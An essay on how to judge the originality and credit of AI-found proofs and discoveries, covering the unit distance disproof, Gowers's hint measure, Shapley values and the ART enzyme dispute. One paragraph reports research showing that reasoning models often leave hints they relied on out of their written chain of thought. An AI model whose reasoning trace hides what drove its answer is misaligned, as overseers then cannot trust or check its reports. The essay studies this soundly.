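The 16 can be explained by treating the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Some ordinary primes then split into two factors, such as 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i) and 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i). Multiplying one factor of 5 by one factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i, and choosing the other factor of 13 gives (2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i. Both are at distance √65 from zero. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of choices, but it also increases the distance, which requires a bigger grid.

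With the best balance between these effects, Erdős got about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), by nine outside mathematicians, gives a shorter version of the proof and each mathematician's reflections on it.

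The construction replaces the numbers a + bi with larger number systems called number fields, which mathematicians make by adding the roots of an equation to the fractions. A field's degree measures its size. The fractions with i added have degree 2, and other fields have degree 200 or 2,000. A suitable prime splits into more factors as the degree rises, so a fixed set of primes gives more choices. The points now have many coordinates, each a position in a plane, and the proof keeps only one of them. This loses no unit distances, because the construction's steps have length 1 in every coordinate.

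Let f be the number of these coordinates. The arrangement has at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ/2 unit distances, where A and B don't depend on f. If A is larger than B, the exponent is at least about

log A / log B > 1,

however large f becomes. With invented values of B = 100 and A = 110, the exponent would be 1.02. In the shorter proof by Alon and colleagues it exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but one of them, Will Sawin, has since shown that δ can be 0.014.

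### Old ingredients and a new step

Alon and colleagues traced most of the proof to earlier work. The table sorts the main ingredients.

| Ingredient | Where it already existed | How the AI's proof used it |
|---|---|---|
| A grid with many equal distances | Erdős, 1946 | Generalised it to other number fields |
| Counting numbers of length 1 in one fixed field | Earlier papers in number theory | Counted them in an endless sequence of fields |
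| Producing such numbers from primes that split | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, 2007 | Needed many numbers, where the earlier work needed one |
| Infinite "towers" of ever larger fields whose whole numbers do not spread out too fast | Golod and Shafarevich, 1964 | Used them to supply the fields |
| Towers in which chosen primes split | Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, 2021 | Used a weaker form of their argument |
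| Points from such towers, used for codes and sphere packing | Lenstra, 1986; Litsyn and Tsfasman, 1987 | Applied them to a problem in the plane |
| Letting the degree grow without limit to get unit distances in the plane | No earlier source named | The new step |

Even the new step resembles earlier work. Arul Shankar, a number theorist and co-author, says that fixing the primes and varying the field is familiar in some parts of number theory, while a tower of growing degree is much less common. A high-dimensional construction is an obvious thing to try for codes and sphere packings, which are naturally problems in many dimensions, but not for points in a plane.

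How new the proof looks therefore depends on what it is compared with. Nearly all of it is new relative to earlier work on the unit distance problem, but relative to all of mathematics it is a new combination of known ideas with one new step. A reviewer who only asked whether the theorem was new would have missed this difference.

OpenAI's October 2026 release, which reported solutions or progress on 372 problems, seems to contain similar cases. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his, and two papers built on it, in the solutions to two very different problems. He still called the solutions "deeply creative". Sauer already knew the ingredients well, so what surprised him must have been where the AI used them.

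### What the model wrote as it worked

Modern models write long working notes, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before they answer. In the trace for the unit distance problem, the model wrote that the best arrangements might need algebraic numbers of enormous degree. It then raised the possibility that this was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples", and added, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

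Shankar reports that the model spent most of the trace trying to refute the conjecture, though most experts believed it. The model went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. He thinks this suggests some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. The trace alone doesn't show how much each contributed. One test would be to give the model unfamiliar statements, half of them true, and see whether it spends more time trying to refute the false ones. If it tries equally hard to refute the true ones, its attempt to refute the conjecture in May came more from habit than from intuition.

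OpenAI has released only an abridged version of the trace, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a "rewritten summary". Abridgement can remove wrong turns, and whoever does it knows which idea worked. The October release offers even less. Only ten of its proofs come with the prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

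A complete trace could still leave out something that mattered. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to test questions and looked at the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the questions were short enough to answer without much writing. In a long proof, a model needs its notes to keep track of the argument, but Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, raises the possibility that a lot of "actual thought" lies behind each written step.

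The result matters for originality because the models left out a source. A model may have relied on a paper that its trace never mentions, so a trace is better evidence that a model used a paper than that it didn't. Victor Wang, also a co-author, thinks the unit distance trace probably shows that the model used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna.

OpenAI could test the trace by cutting it off just before the remark about number fields, letting the model continue from there fifty times, and counting how often it returns to the idea. If it did so twice, the idea had about a 4% chance of appearing from that point. This figure would estimate what the model tends to do, whereas AlphaGo's estimated what humans tend to do. But it would show whether the model finds the crucial idea reliably or only by luck. In a related test, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different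 amounts of computing.

### Why had nobody found it?

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, thinks people missed the construction because a good mathematician would have had to meet four conditions at once:

1. Spend significant time on the unit distance problem.
2. Seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős kept saying that he believed it.
3. Think it worth a lot of effort to extend the original construction to other number fields.
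4. Know enough about towers of fields to see that existing theory could finish the job.

Bloom says the AI met all four. That is slightly generous on the first, since OpenAI chose the problem for the model. The other three describe the model's own work and are about persistence and breadth of knowledge more than a single flash of insight. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* makes a similar case.

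Melanie Matchett Wood, a number theorist who had not heard of the problem before, believes that if the same experts had assembled a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the AI's. She adds that nobody would have had a reason to assemble them without the AI's proof.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience suggests that this is optimistic. He had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields before the AI did, using fields of bounded degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that the natural route, choosing one richer field and adding more primes, leads back to exactly Erdős's bound, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. Wood could answer that Tsimerman worked alone and not for long. The experiment she imagines can no longer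 be run with these experts, because they have all read the proof.

Wood also points out that one success does not show how often an AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. The October release gives a rough denominator. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's model had some 4,000 problems to work on, so it reported progress on about 9% of them. Creativity as an ability shows in repeated success, so this rate is better evidence about the model than any single proof.

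Bloom judges an AI proof by whether it "taught us something new about the problem", and for the unit distance proof his answer is "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory is more relevant to such questions than people suspected, but it supplied no powerful new geometric tools. Later work makes the case for yes look somewhat stronger. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Bloom, Sawin and others used similar techniques to settle the sum-product conjecture, which Erdős had posed in the 1970s. But Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two closely related problems, including unit distances in three dimensions.

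### Counting the hints an expert would need

The mathematician W. T. Gowers, who runs a group in automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, has proposed a way to measure how difficult a proof is. He developed the idea in discussions with three colleagues and calls it "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Gowers replaces the program with hints and the computer with experts, so a proof is difficult if experts would need a long sequence of hints to reconstruct it.

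He measures the hints in bits, as if experts had a book that translates sequences of 0s and 1s into advice. Advice that is often useful gets a short code. "Look for a proof" and "look for a counterexample" might be coded as 0 and 1, which makes each a one-bit hint.

Hint length alone isn't enough, because an expert could do without a k-bit hint by trying all 2ᵏ possible ones. Gowers therefore suggests a difficulty of roughly

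2ᵏ + t,

where t is the time an expert needs to reconstruct the proof with the hints in hand. More hints make t smaller and 2ᵏ larger, and the difficulty is the smallest total that any set of hints gives.

The table gives an invented example in which checking one guess takes an hour and each row adds a hint to those in the rows above. The last column includes a correction for surprise.

| Hints the expert has | k (bits) | t (hours) | 2ᵏ + t | Corrected for surprise |
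|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100,000 | 100,001 | 100,001 |
| Look for a counterexample | 1 | 50,000 | 50,002 | 50,020 |
| Generalise the best known construction | 4 | 20,000 | 20,016 | 20,160 |
| Let the degree of the fields grow, with primes of bounded size | 10 | 500 | 1,524 | 10,740 |
| Most of the remaining details | 15 | 50 | 32,818 | 327,730 |

The total is smallest, at 1,524, with ten bits of hints. Spelling out the remaining details would save the expert 450 hours, but it would add far more than that to the guessing part of the total.

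The correction applies to short hints that hardly anyone would think of. Gowers admits that it never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture, so for him "look for a counterexample" was worth more than one bit. He gives no formula, but by the standard one in information theory, a hint with probability p is worth log₂(1/p) bits. If experts had put the chance of a counterexample at 5%, the hint would be worth log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The factor for that hint would rise from 2 to 20, and the difficulty from 1,524 to 10,740. By the same formula, a move that humans would make once in 10,000 times is worth about 13 bits.

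The first two hints are Gowers's own. The third came from Sawin, who thought it would help a great deal but probably not reduce the rest of the proof to an exercise. Gowers suspects that the full sequence would still be fairly short, since most of the ideas were in print and "look it up" is a small hint. He guesses that experts would have needed much more help to find Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof, which nearly settled Erdős's related problem about distinct distances, because it had several surprising ideas with no obvious connection to the problem. He says he is "speculating wildly".

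The measure has practical weaknesses. It adds a number of guesses to a number of hours, which makes sense only if someone fixes how long a guess takes. As Gowers notes, it also leaves out the time spent exploring wrong hints. If the expert in the example spent the full 500 hours on each of the 1,024 possible ten-bit hints, guessing would take 512,000 hours, which is longer than working without hints. The result also depends on which experts receive the hints and when. For example, "try fields of growing degree" became a much less surprising suggestion after May 2026.

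Still, an evaluator could estimate this quantity by giving the hints one at a time to mathematicians who have not seen the proof and recording how long they take. For the unit distance problem, such people are becoming scarce, but a language model whose training data ended before May 2026 would be a usable substitute. The evaluator could run it hundreds of times with different hints and without web access. The result would be a measure of difficulty relative to that model, and other evaluators could repeat the experiment exactly.

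### Did Gowers's guess survive the next six months?

Gowers first misunderstood the result as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening adjusting his view of the world. Learning the next morning that it was a disproof was "a big relief", because a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, whereas a proof seemed to require a major new idea. He suggested that AI might have a distinct advantage on certain styles of problem, provided the proofs were not too complex. But he also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected.

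Of the 372 results in the October release, Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples, or 21%. The rest prove general statements or special cases of them. In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) looked at the 300 open problems that papers mention most and found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. The two groups of results cover different problems and very different lengths of time, so the gap means little. But these counts don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

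However, counting counterexamples does not measure how many hints were needed, because a clever counterexample may need more hints than a general proof. The three most famous later proofs are more direct evidence about Gowers's guess.

OpenAI's model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how waves focus, on 18 October. Mathematicians had settled the two-dimensional case in 2019, and the model proved it in every dimension. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, says that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. An expert would presumably need a fairly long hint to arrive at such an equation, because no book of generic advice would contain it. (The same announcement also included a disproof, of a widely believed conjecture in computer science called the exponential time hypothesis.)

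On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem states that no short sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix. It rules out every possible short method, so nobody could prove it by stumbling on an example. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in a November 2026 post called *VP ≠ VNP*, rated it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. It is not known how many hints an expert would have needed to prove it.

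The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution, is the hardest test of the guess. In a March interview quoted in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Terence Tao said mathematicians prize such problems because they expect a solution to need new mathematics or a new connection between areas. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) compares the event to move 37. The comparison works better for the shock the two events caused than for how likely a human was to do the same, because nobody has estimated that likelihood for this proof.

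*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement by Alpöge that gives some hints about how he and Claude reached the proof. The proof descends from Stepanov's argument for a simpler, related problem. That argument depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function vanishes at the same point, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem, and this led him and Claude to imitate multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one symmetric setting to another. Claude then proposed that the chain should have √X links for a count of primes up to X, so a count up to a million would need a thousand links.

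Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", then added, "And yet, what else could it be?" A hint like this takes only a few symbols to write, so an uncorrected k would make it look easy, and Gowers wanted the correction for such cases. Alpöge's remark also illustrates Tsimerman's warning that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious.

The rest of the hint sequence is unknown because nobody has understood the proof. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that the checkers accepted it within a day, but that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages before he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". This length does not measure difficulty in Gowers's sense, which depends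 on the shortest hints that would work. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively and soon. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves.

Gowers was at first relieved that AI could refute but not prove, and that relief lasted about five months. His more careful guess, that AI finds proofs only when the hint sequence is short, looks doubtful after the AI results on local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis, but no one has measured the hint sequence for either. Williams reports that mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it holds up, it will allow a comparison with human work, because a person had come close to the same theorem by another route.

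Nobody can yet answer Bloom's question about what a proof taught in the case of the Riemann hypothesis. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, conclude that the AI's result isn't a proof, because a proof has to give people insight. That is a dispute about the word "proof", and someone can record that the theorem is established and the explanation is missing without taking a side. But the missing explanation does affect judgments of originality, because people can't compare the ideas with earlier ones until they can state them.

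### Copied, looked up or found again

A computer check can establish that a proof is correct without showing whether it is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His website had listed the problems as open because he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had done a useful literature search that found published papers containing solutions.

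Feng and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in a more systematic study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*. They tried Google's Gemini on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open and got results on 13. Eight of those already had published solutions, and the other five seemed to be new. The team warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces an argument from its training data without any sign that it is doing so.

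An agent can arrive at a known result in at least three ways: by looking it up, by reproducing it from training, or by working it out without having seen it. A complete log would show a lookup. The other two can look identical in the log, because a model that learned a proof in training may still write out plausible steps and wrong turns before reaching it. Only a search of the training data can tell them apart.

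Some results lie between old and new. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a research agent that designs algorithms and has a separate reviewer agent to check for novelty. Kulkarni says that one of its theorems may also be derivable from a 2023 paper. For a result like this, the hint measure is more informative than a yes-or-no judgment of novelty. The theorem adds little if an expert whose only hint is the 2023 paper can derive it in an afternoon, but it adds a good deal if the derivation takes three months, even though the starting point was already published.

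The unit distance proof was almost certainly not copied wholesale, because combinatorialists had worked on the problem for 80 years and would have known of a published disproof. Copying can't be ruled out this way for most results, so evaluators also test agents on material that appeared only after the training data ended. One of the October 2026 audits of novelty checks did this with disguised papers.

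Suppose an agent proves 60 of 100 theorems published before its training data ended and 45 of 100 similar theorems published afterwards. The gap is 15 points with a standard error of about 7, so it is probably not chance. Memory could then account for roughly a quarter of the earlier successes. This estimate depends on how closely the two sets match. If the later theorems are harder, the gap overstates the role of memory, and if some of them circulated as preprints or talks before the cut-off, the gap understates it.

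In February 2026, eleven mathematicians tried a stricter version called First Proof. They published ten questions from their own research whose answers they had never posted, and kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try an AI on them. AI systems answered several correctly. No model can have memorised those proofs, though its training data may well have included the ideas they rely on.

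The chemist could run the same kind of test on her agent. She would choose reactions for which someone published a better catalyst after the model's training data ended, turn off web search, and see how often the agent proposes that catalyst or one that works as well. She would also have to check what she and her colleagues had typed into earlier sessions, because unpublished results can reach a model through its users. The dispute over a CRISPR-like enzyme system is about this issue.

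## How can credit be divided among an AI, its users and its sources?

If an unpublished result reached the chemist's agent through another user, that user helped to find her catalyst without knowing it. So did the people who compiled the agent's database and those who wrote its training text. Each person's causal contribution is the part of the result that would have been missing without them. Their credit is the praise or legal rights they deserve for that contribution.

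Causal contribution and credit often differ. The agent would have found nothing without the laboratory's electricity, but the power company shouldn't be listed as an author. Newton and Leibniz both deserve credit for calculus, even though we would have it if only one of them had lived. Assigning credit also raises the argument that only a conscious maker can earn praise. An evaluator can avoid that argument by measuring causal contribution, for example by removing a database and seeing how the results change.

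### Taking one contributor away

The simplest way to measure a contribution is to remove one party, run the project again and compare the results. Let v(S) be what a group S achieves, measured here as the percentage chance of finding a working catalyst within a month. The contribution of one party is then

v(everyone) − v(everyone except that party).

Suppose the chemist, an AI and a database of reactions work on the problem in every possible combination, many times each, with these invented results:

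| Who takes part | Chance of success (%) |
|---|---|
| Researcher alone | 12 |
| AI alone | 0 |
| Database alone | 0 |
| Researcher and AI | 42 |
| Researcher and database | 30 |
| AI and database | 18 |
| All three | 90 |

Removing the researcher lowers the score by 90 − 18 = 72 points, removing the AI lowers it by 60, and removing the database lowers it by 48. These drops add up to 180, twice the 90 points to be divided. The three work much better together than apart, so this method counts the benefit of combining them several times.

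### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a division that always adds up. Imagine that the parties join the project one at a time, and note how much each adds on arrival. Then average over every order in which they could have joined:

share of a party = average over all orders of [v(earlier arrivals and this party) − v(earlier arrivals)].

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | AI adds | Database adds |
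|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, AI, database | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| Researcher, database, AI | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| AI, researcher, database | 42 | 0 | 48 |
| AI, database, researcher | 72 | 0 | 18 |
| Database, researcher, AI | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Database, AI, researcher | 72 | 18 | 0 |
| **Average** | **40** | **28** | **22** |

Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two parties that make the same difference to every group get the same share. A party that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two projects have the same parties, each party's share of the combined project is the sum of its shares in the two.

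These conditions are sensible for dividing profits among business partners but less convincing for assigning praise. A collaborator who guessed the right metal would receive the same share as one who spent a year working it out, if both made the same difference.

The method also requires testing every possible group of parties. With n parties there are 2ⁿ groups, so a researcher, an AI and thirty papers make more than four billion. Evaluators can instead estimate the shares from a random sample of the orders in which the parties could join. People are harder to rerun than software. A chemist who has seen the answer cannot search for it afresh, so someone with similar training has to take her place.

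Removing the researcher is also hard to define, since an agent does nothing without a prompt. The evaluator has to substitute a standard prompt, and if she makes it detailed, her own ideas get counted in the AI's share. Some alignment researchers have tried a more limited version of this experiment, comparing runs with and without human research directions.

### When contributions overlap

Suppose the AI learned the whole database in training, and the researcher could also get everything she needs by searching the database herself. She now has a 90% chance of success with the AI, the database or both. Alone she still has a 12% chance, and without her the AI and the database achieve nothing. Removing only one of them leaves her chance at 90%, so the simple method gives each a contribution of zero, although removing both would lower her chance by 78 percentage points.

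Shapley values avoid this, giving the researcher 64 points and the AI and the database 13 each. But it is odd for the AI and the database to get equal shares, because the AI knows the answer only thanks to the people who compiled the database. If removing the database means that it never existed, the AI would not have learned its contents, and the researcher and the AI together would succeed only 12% of the time. The researcher's share is then 51 points, the database's 39 and the AI's zero. The shares therefore depend heavily on whether the evaluator withholds a source during the run or tests what would have happened if it had never existed, and for a modern model she can usually do only the former.

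Copies of a source also distort the shares. If another website puts up an exact mirror of the database, the researcher has three interchangeable sources instead of two. Each source's share falls from 13 to 6.5, and the researcher's rises from 64 to 70.5, even though she has done nothing more.

Shapley values can still be useful despite these problems, but a reader learns little from a percentage alone. The evaluator should list the parties, explain what removing each one involved, and publish the table of results she used to calculate the shares, so that others can redo the calculation with different choices.

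### Counting the user's share of a text

Reruns need many attempts at the same problem. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure that needs only the user's input, the finished text, and a language model that can report probabilities. By the same formula as for hints, a text y to which the model gives the probability p(y) carries information I(y) = −log p(y). Once the model has the user's input x, the text becomes less surprising, and its information falls to I(y | x) = −log p(y | x). The human share is the proportion of the surprise that the input removed:

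human share = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y).

Suppose a paragraph carries 500 bits of information. If a one-line request lowers this to 420, the human share is 80/500 = 16%. If the user instead pastes in a full draft for polishing, the information might fall to 35 bits, for a human share of 93%. Xie and colleagues report nearly these values for two real conversations, 16.14% for a creative writing request and 92.86% for an edit.

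Xie's team tested the measure on abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems that models had written from a full draft, a summary, a title or a subject. The score fell as the input shrank, as it should. Three people also judged which example in each of 1,500 pairs owed more to the human, and the measure ranked 95.93% of the pairs the same way. The agreement was high partly because the team used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. Most disagreements involved pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.2, so the measure is better at distinguishing a polished draft from text written from a one-line request than at distinguishing two similar collaborations.

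The measure suits research less well than writing, because it counts how much of the wording a user determined, not how much her input mattered. By Bayes' rule, an input can't remove more surprise from the report than the input itself contains. So if the chemist types a ten-bit hint and the agent writes a 2,000-bit report, her share is at most 10/2,000, or 0.5%, even if the agent would never have found the catalyst without the hint. Gowers's hint measure would count the same ten bits as most of the solution if they saved an expert years of work. A user who pastes in a page of serial numbers for the report to repeat would score highly without contributing any ideas.

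The formula also leaves out selection. If the chemist discards 49 drafts and keeps the fiftieth, it covers only one input and one output. What the user did not supply is not necessarily the AI's contribution either, since it includes the effects of the training text, the papers the agent opened and chance. Xie and colleagues themselves warn against equating informational contribution with creativity or originality, and say that editing and selecting may matter for authorship.

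### An enzyme system with two finders

A dispute in the autumn of 2026 shows how hard these measures are to apply to real research. Biologists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial immune system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's agents had found a similar layout in viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, sits beside a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and does not know what it does.

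*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that began with one research brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent found ART on a detour, while reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. It wrote that it could see a repeat "by eye", then counted the repeats and searched the literature before filing its report.

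Anthropic's post says that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Other company accounts give Claude less of the credit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that ART was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". It also quotes the technical report, which says that the search ran without human intervention but that "the authors directed the analysis" afterwards. This fits poorly with the post's claim that the scientists' part was "limited to the initial prompt and the lab work".

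Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. They had nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" but had not published anything about them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre told CNN that "it is essentially the same finding". He had also used Claude heavily and kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems on a private Claude account.

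Mestre thinks it more plausible that prior knowledge and human direction played a larger part in Claude's result than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) reports that he bases this on the prompt, which set a narrow biological problem, and on the dataset, which experts had already computed. He does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took the Copenhagen work, and he says he cannot show how Claude reached its result. Even if Claude had not drawn on that work, he would call the result AI-assisted science.

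Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any published work describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The first point does not contradict Mestre, who never claimed to have published. ART may well be new to the literature, but if his account is right, it was already known. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, also said that many researchers know about these systems, though they could know about the enzymes without having noticed the repeats.

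Claude has the strongest claim to credit for the search itself. Nobody told the agents to look for repeats, as far as the published accounts show, and an agent noticed them while following its own lead. But "autonomously discovered" seems too strong for a project in which people chose the enzyme family, supplied the prepared data, and directed the later analysis. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin similarly said that such systems handle grunt work well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that senior molecular biologists make up four of the six authors.

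The agents' causal contribution also depends on when someone measures it. Without them, Anthropic would not have had ART after 21.5 hours. But if the Copenhagen team would have published in a year or two, biology would have had ART by 2028 either way. The same reasoning makes Copenhagen's contribution look small, since Anthropic has now published. If the two groups worked independently, Shapley values would split credit for the finding equally between them, whichever came first. Scientists, however, care a great deal about who was first and usually settle it by publication date, so an unpublished thesis gives Mestre a weak claim to priority.

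*Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises a different objection from *MIT Technology Review*, that AI companies insist their systems make the discoveries instead of presenting them as tools like microscopes. Rerunning the work without the AI cannot resolve this objection, because taking away a microscope can also prevent a discovery, and we still credit the biologist.

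### Records that would settle it

The dispute contains several factual questions, and each has records that bear on it.

| Question | Records that would help | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Did both groups find the same thing? | Dated drafts and lists of the genes and viruses involved | Copenhagen and Anthropic |
| Did Copenhagen's work reach the model in training? | The list of training data, its cut-off date and the settings on Mestre's account | Mostly Anthropic |
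| Did it reach the agents during the search? | A log of every file, database and web page they opened | Anthropic |
| How far did people narrow the search beforehand? | The full brief, its earlier drafts and any earlier searches that found nothing | Anthropic |
| Who picked ART for laboratory work? | All 19 reports and the reviewers' notes | Anthropic |
| Who led the later analysis? | Every instruction that the authors gave Claude after the search | Anthropic |

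Earlier searches matter because a team that tries ten briefs and reports the one that worked has supplied part of the answer by choosing it. The choice among the 19 reports matters less. It supplies about four bits of information, too little to account for much of the result, although it shows that people judged the value of the finding.

An outside auditor would have to read some of these records in confidence, since neither Anthropic's training data nor an unpublished thesis is likely to become public. Mestre wants researchers to have control over their data in advance, with explicit consent instead of vague defaults, a clear separation between what a model processes in a conversation and what its developer trains it on, and checks on which connected services an agent can open. He says extensions had given Claude access to his team's Google Drive and Slack messages, so material could have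 reached it through those services as well as through his chats.

Anthropic could also repeat the search, using the same model with no access to anything published since September. Suppose ART turned up in 15 of 20 runs with the original brief, but in only 2 of 20 when the brief was simply to find something unusual. The choice of enzyme family would then account for much of the success. Running the search on raw sequences instead of prepared clusters would show how much the people who prepared the clusters contributed. Anthropic could test for a leak by using a model whose training data ended before Mestre's team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If that model found ART, a leak would not be necessary to explain the result, but a failure might only mean that the older model was weaker.

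### How patent law separates the invention from the inventor

Patent examiners in the United States already separate some of these questions. They check whether an invention is new compared with what was public before the filing date, and whether it would have been obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field. An unpublished draft on a private account would not normally count as public, so examiners would leave the Copenhagen work out of the comparison.

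Neither test depends on how the inventor arrived at the invention. In 1941 the Supreme Court wrote that a patentable device must reveal "the flash of creative genius", which seemed to exclude inventions made by patient trial and error. Congress responded with section 103 of the Patent Act of 1952, which provides that patentability does not depend on "the manner in which the invention was made". An agent that tested every compound in a library could therefore have found a patentable catalyst, though some philosophers would deny that such a search was creative.

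AI also affects the obviousness test. The legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that as inventive machines become standard equipment, the person of ordinary skill will be someone who uses one, so far more inventions will count as obvious. If any chemist with an agent could have found the catalyst in an afternoon, it seems right to call it obvious, and an evaluator could test this by giving several agents the same problem.

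US patent law does not allow an AI to be named as an inventor. In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the sole inventor of both. The Patent Office rejected the applications, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the decision in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). The Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", and the judges held that this means a human being. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

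A person who uses AI can still be an inventor if she conceived the invention. Courts define conception as forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. In February 2024 the Patent Office told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly, a test borrowed from cases with human co-inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 because it reasoned that a test for comparing people does not apply when one party is software. The office now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database, and applies the ordinary rule of conception. Examiners therefore look for a person who had the whole idea and do not have to measure the AI's share.

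Whether the chemist counts as an inventor depends on what she had in mind before the agent answered. If she specified nickel particles in porous carbon and used the agent to check how thick the shell should be, she has a strong claim. If she typed one sentence asking for a cheaper catalyst, she had only a goal, and courts have long held that a general goal or research plan is not conception. The compound could then be new, useful and far from obvious, yet have no legally recognised inventor. The Patent Office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, so the problem may surface only years later, when a competitor challenges the patent and asks for her prompts.

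### Why journals do not accept AI authors

Journals also separate contribution from credit, but they do so because an author must be accountable for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose rules many journals outside medicine also follow, requires an author to meet four conditions: contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or revise it, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it. A research agent can plausibly meet the first two. In 2023 the committee added that journals should not list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, took the same position that year and noted that software has no legal standing to declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement.

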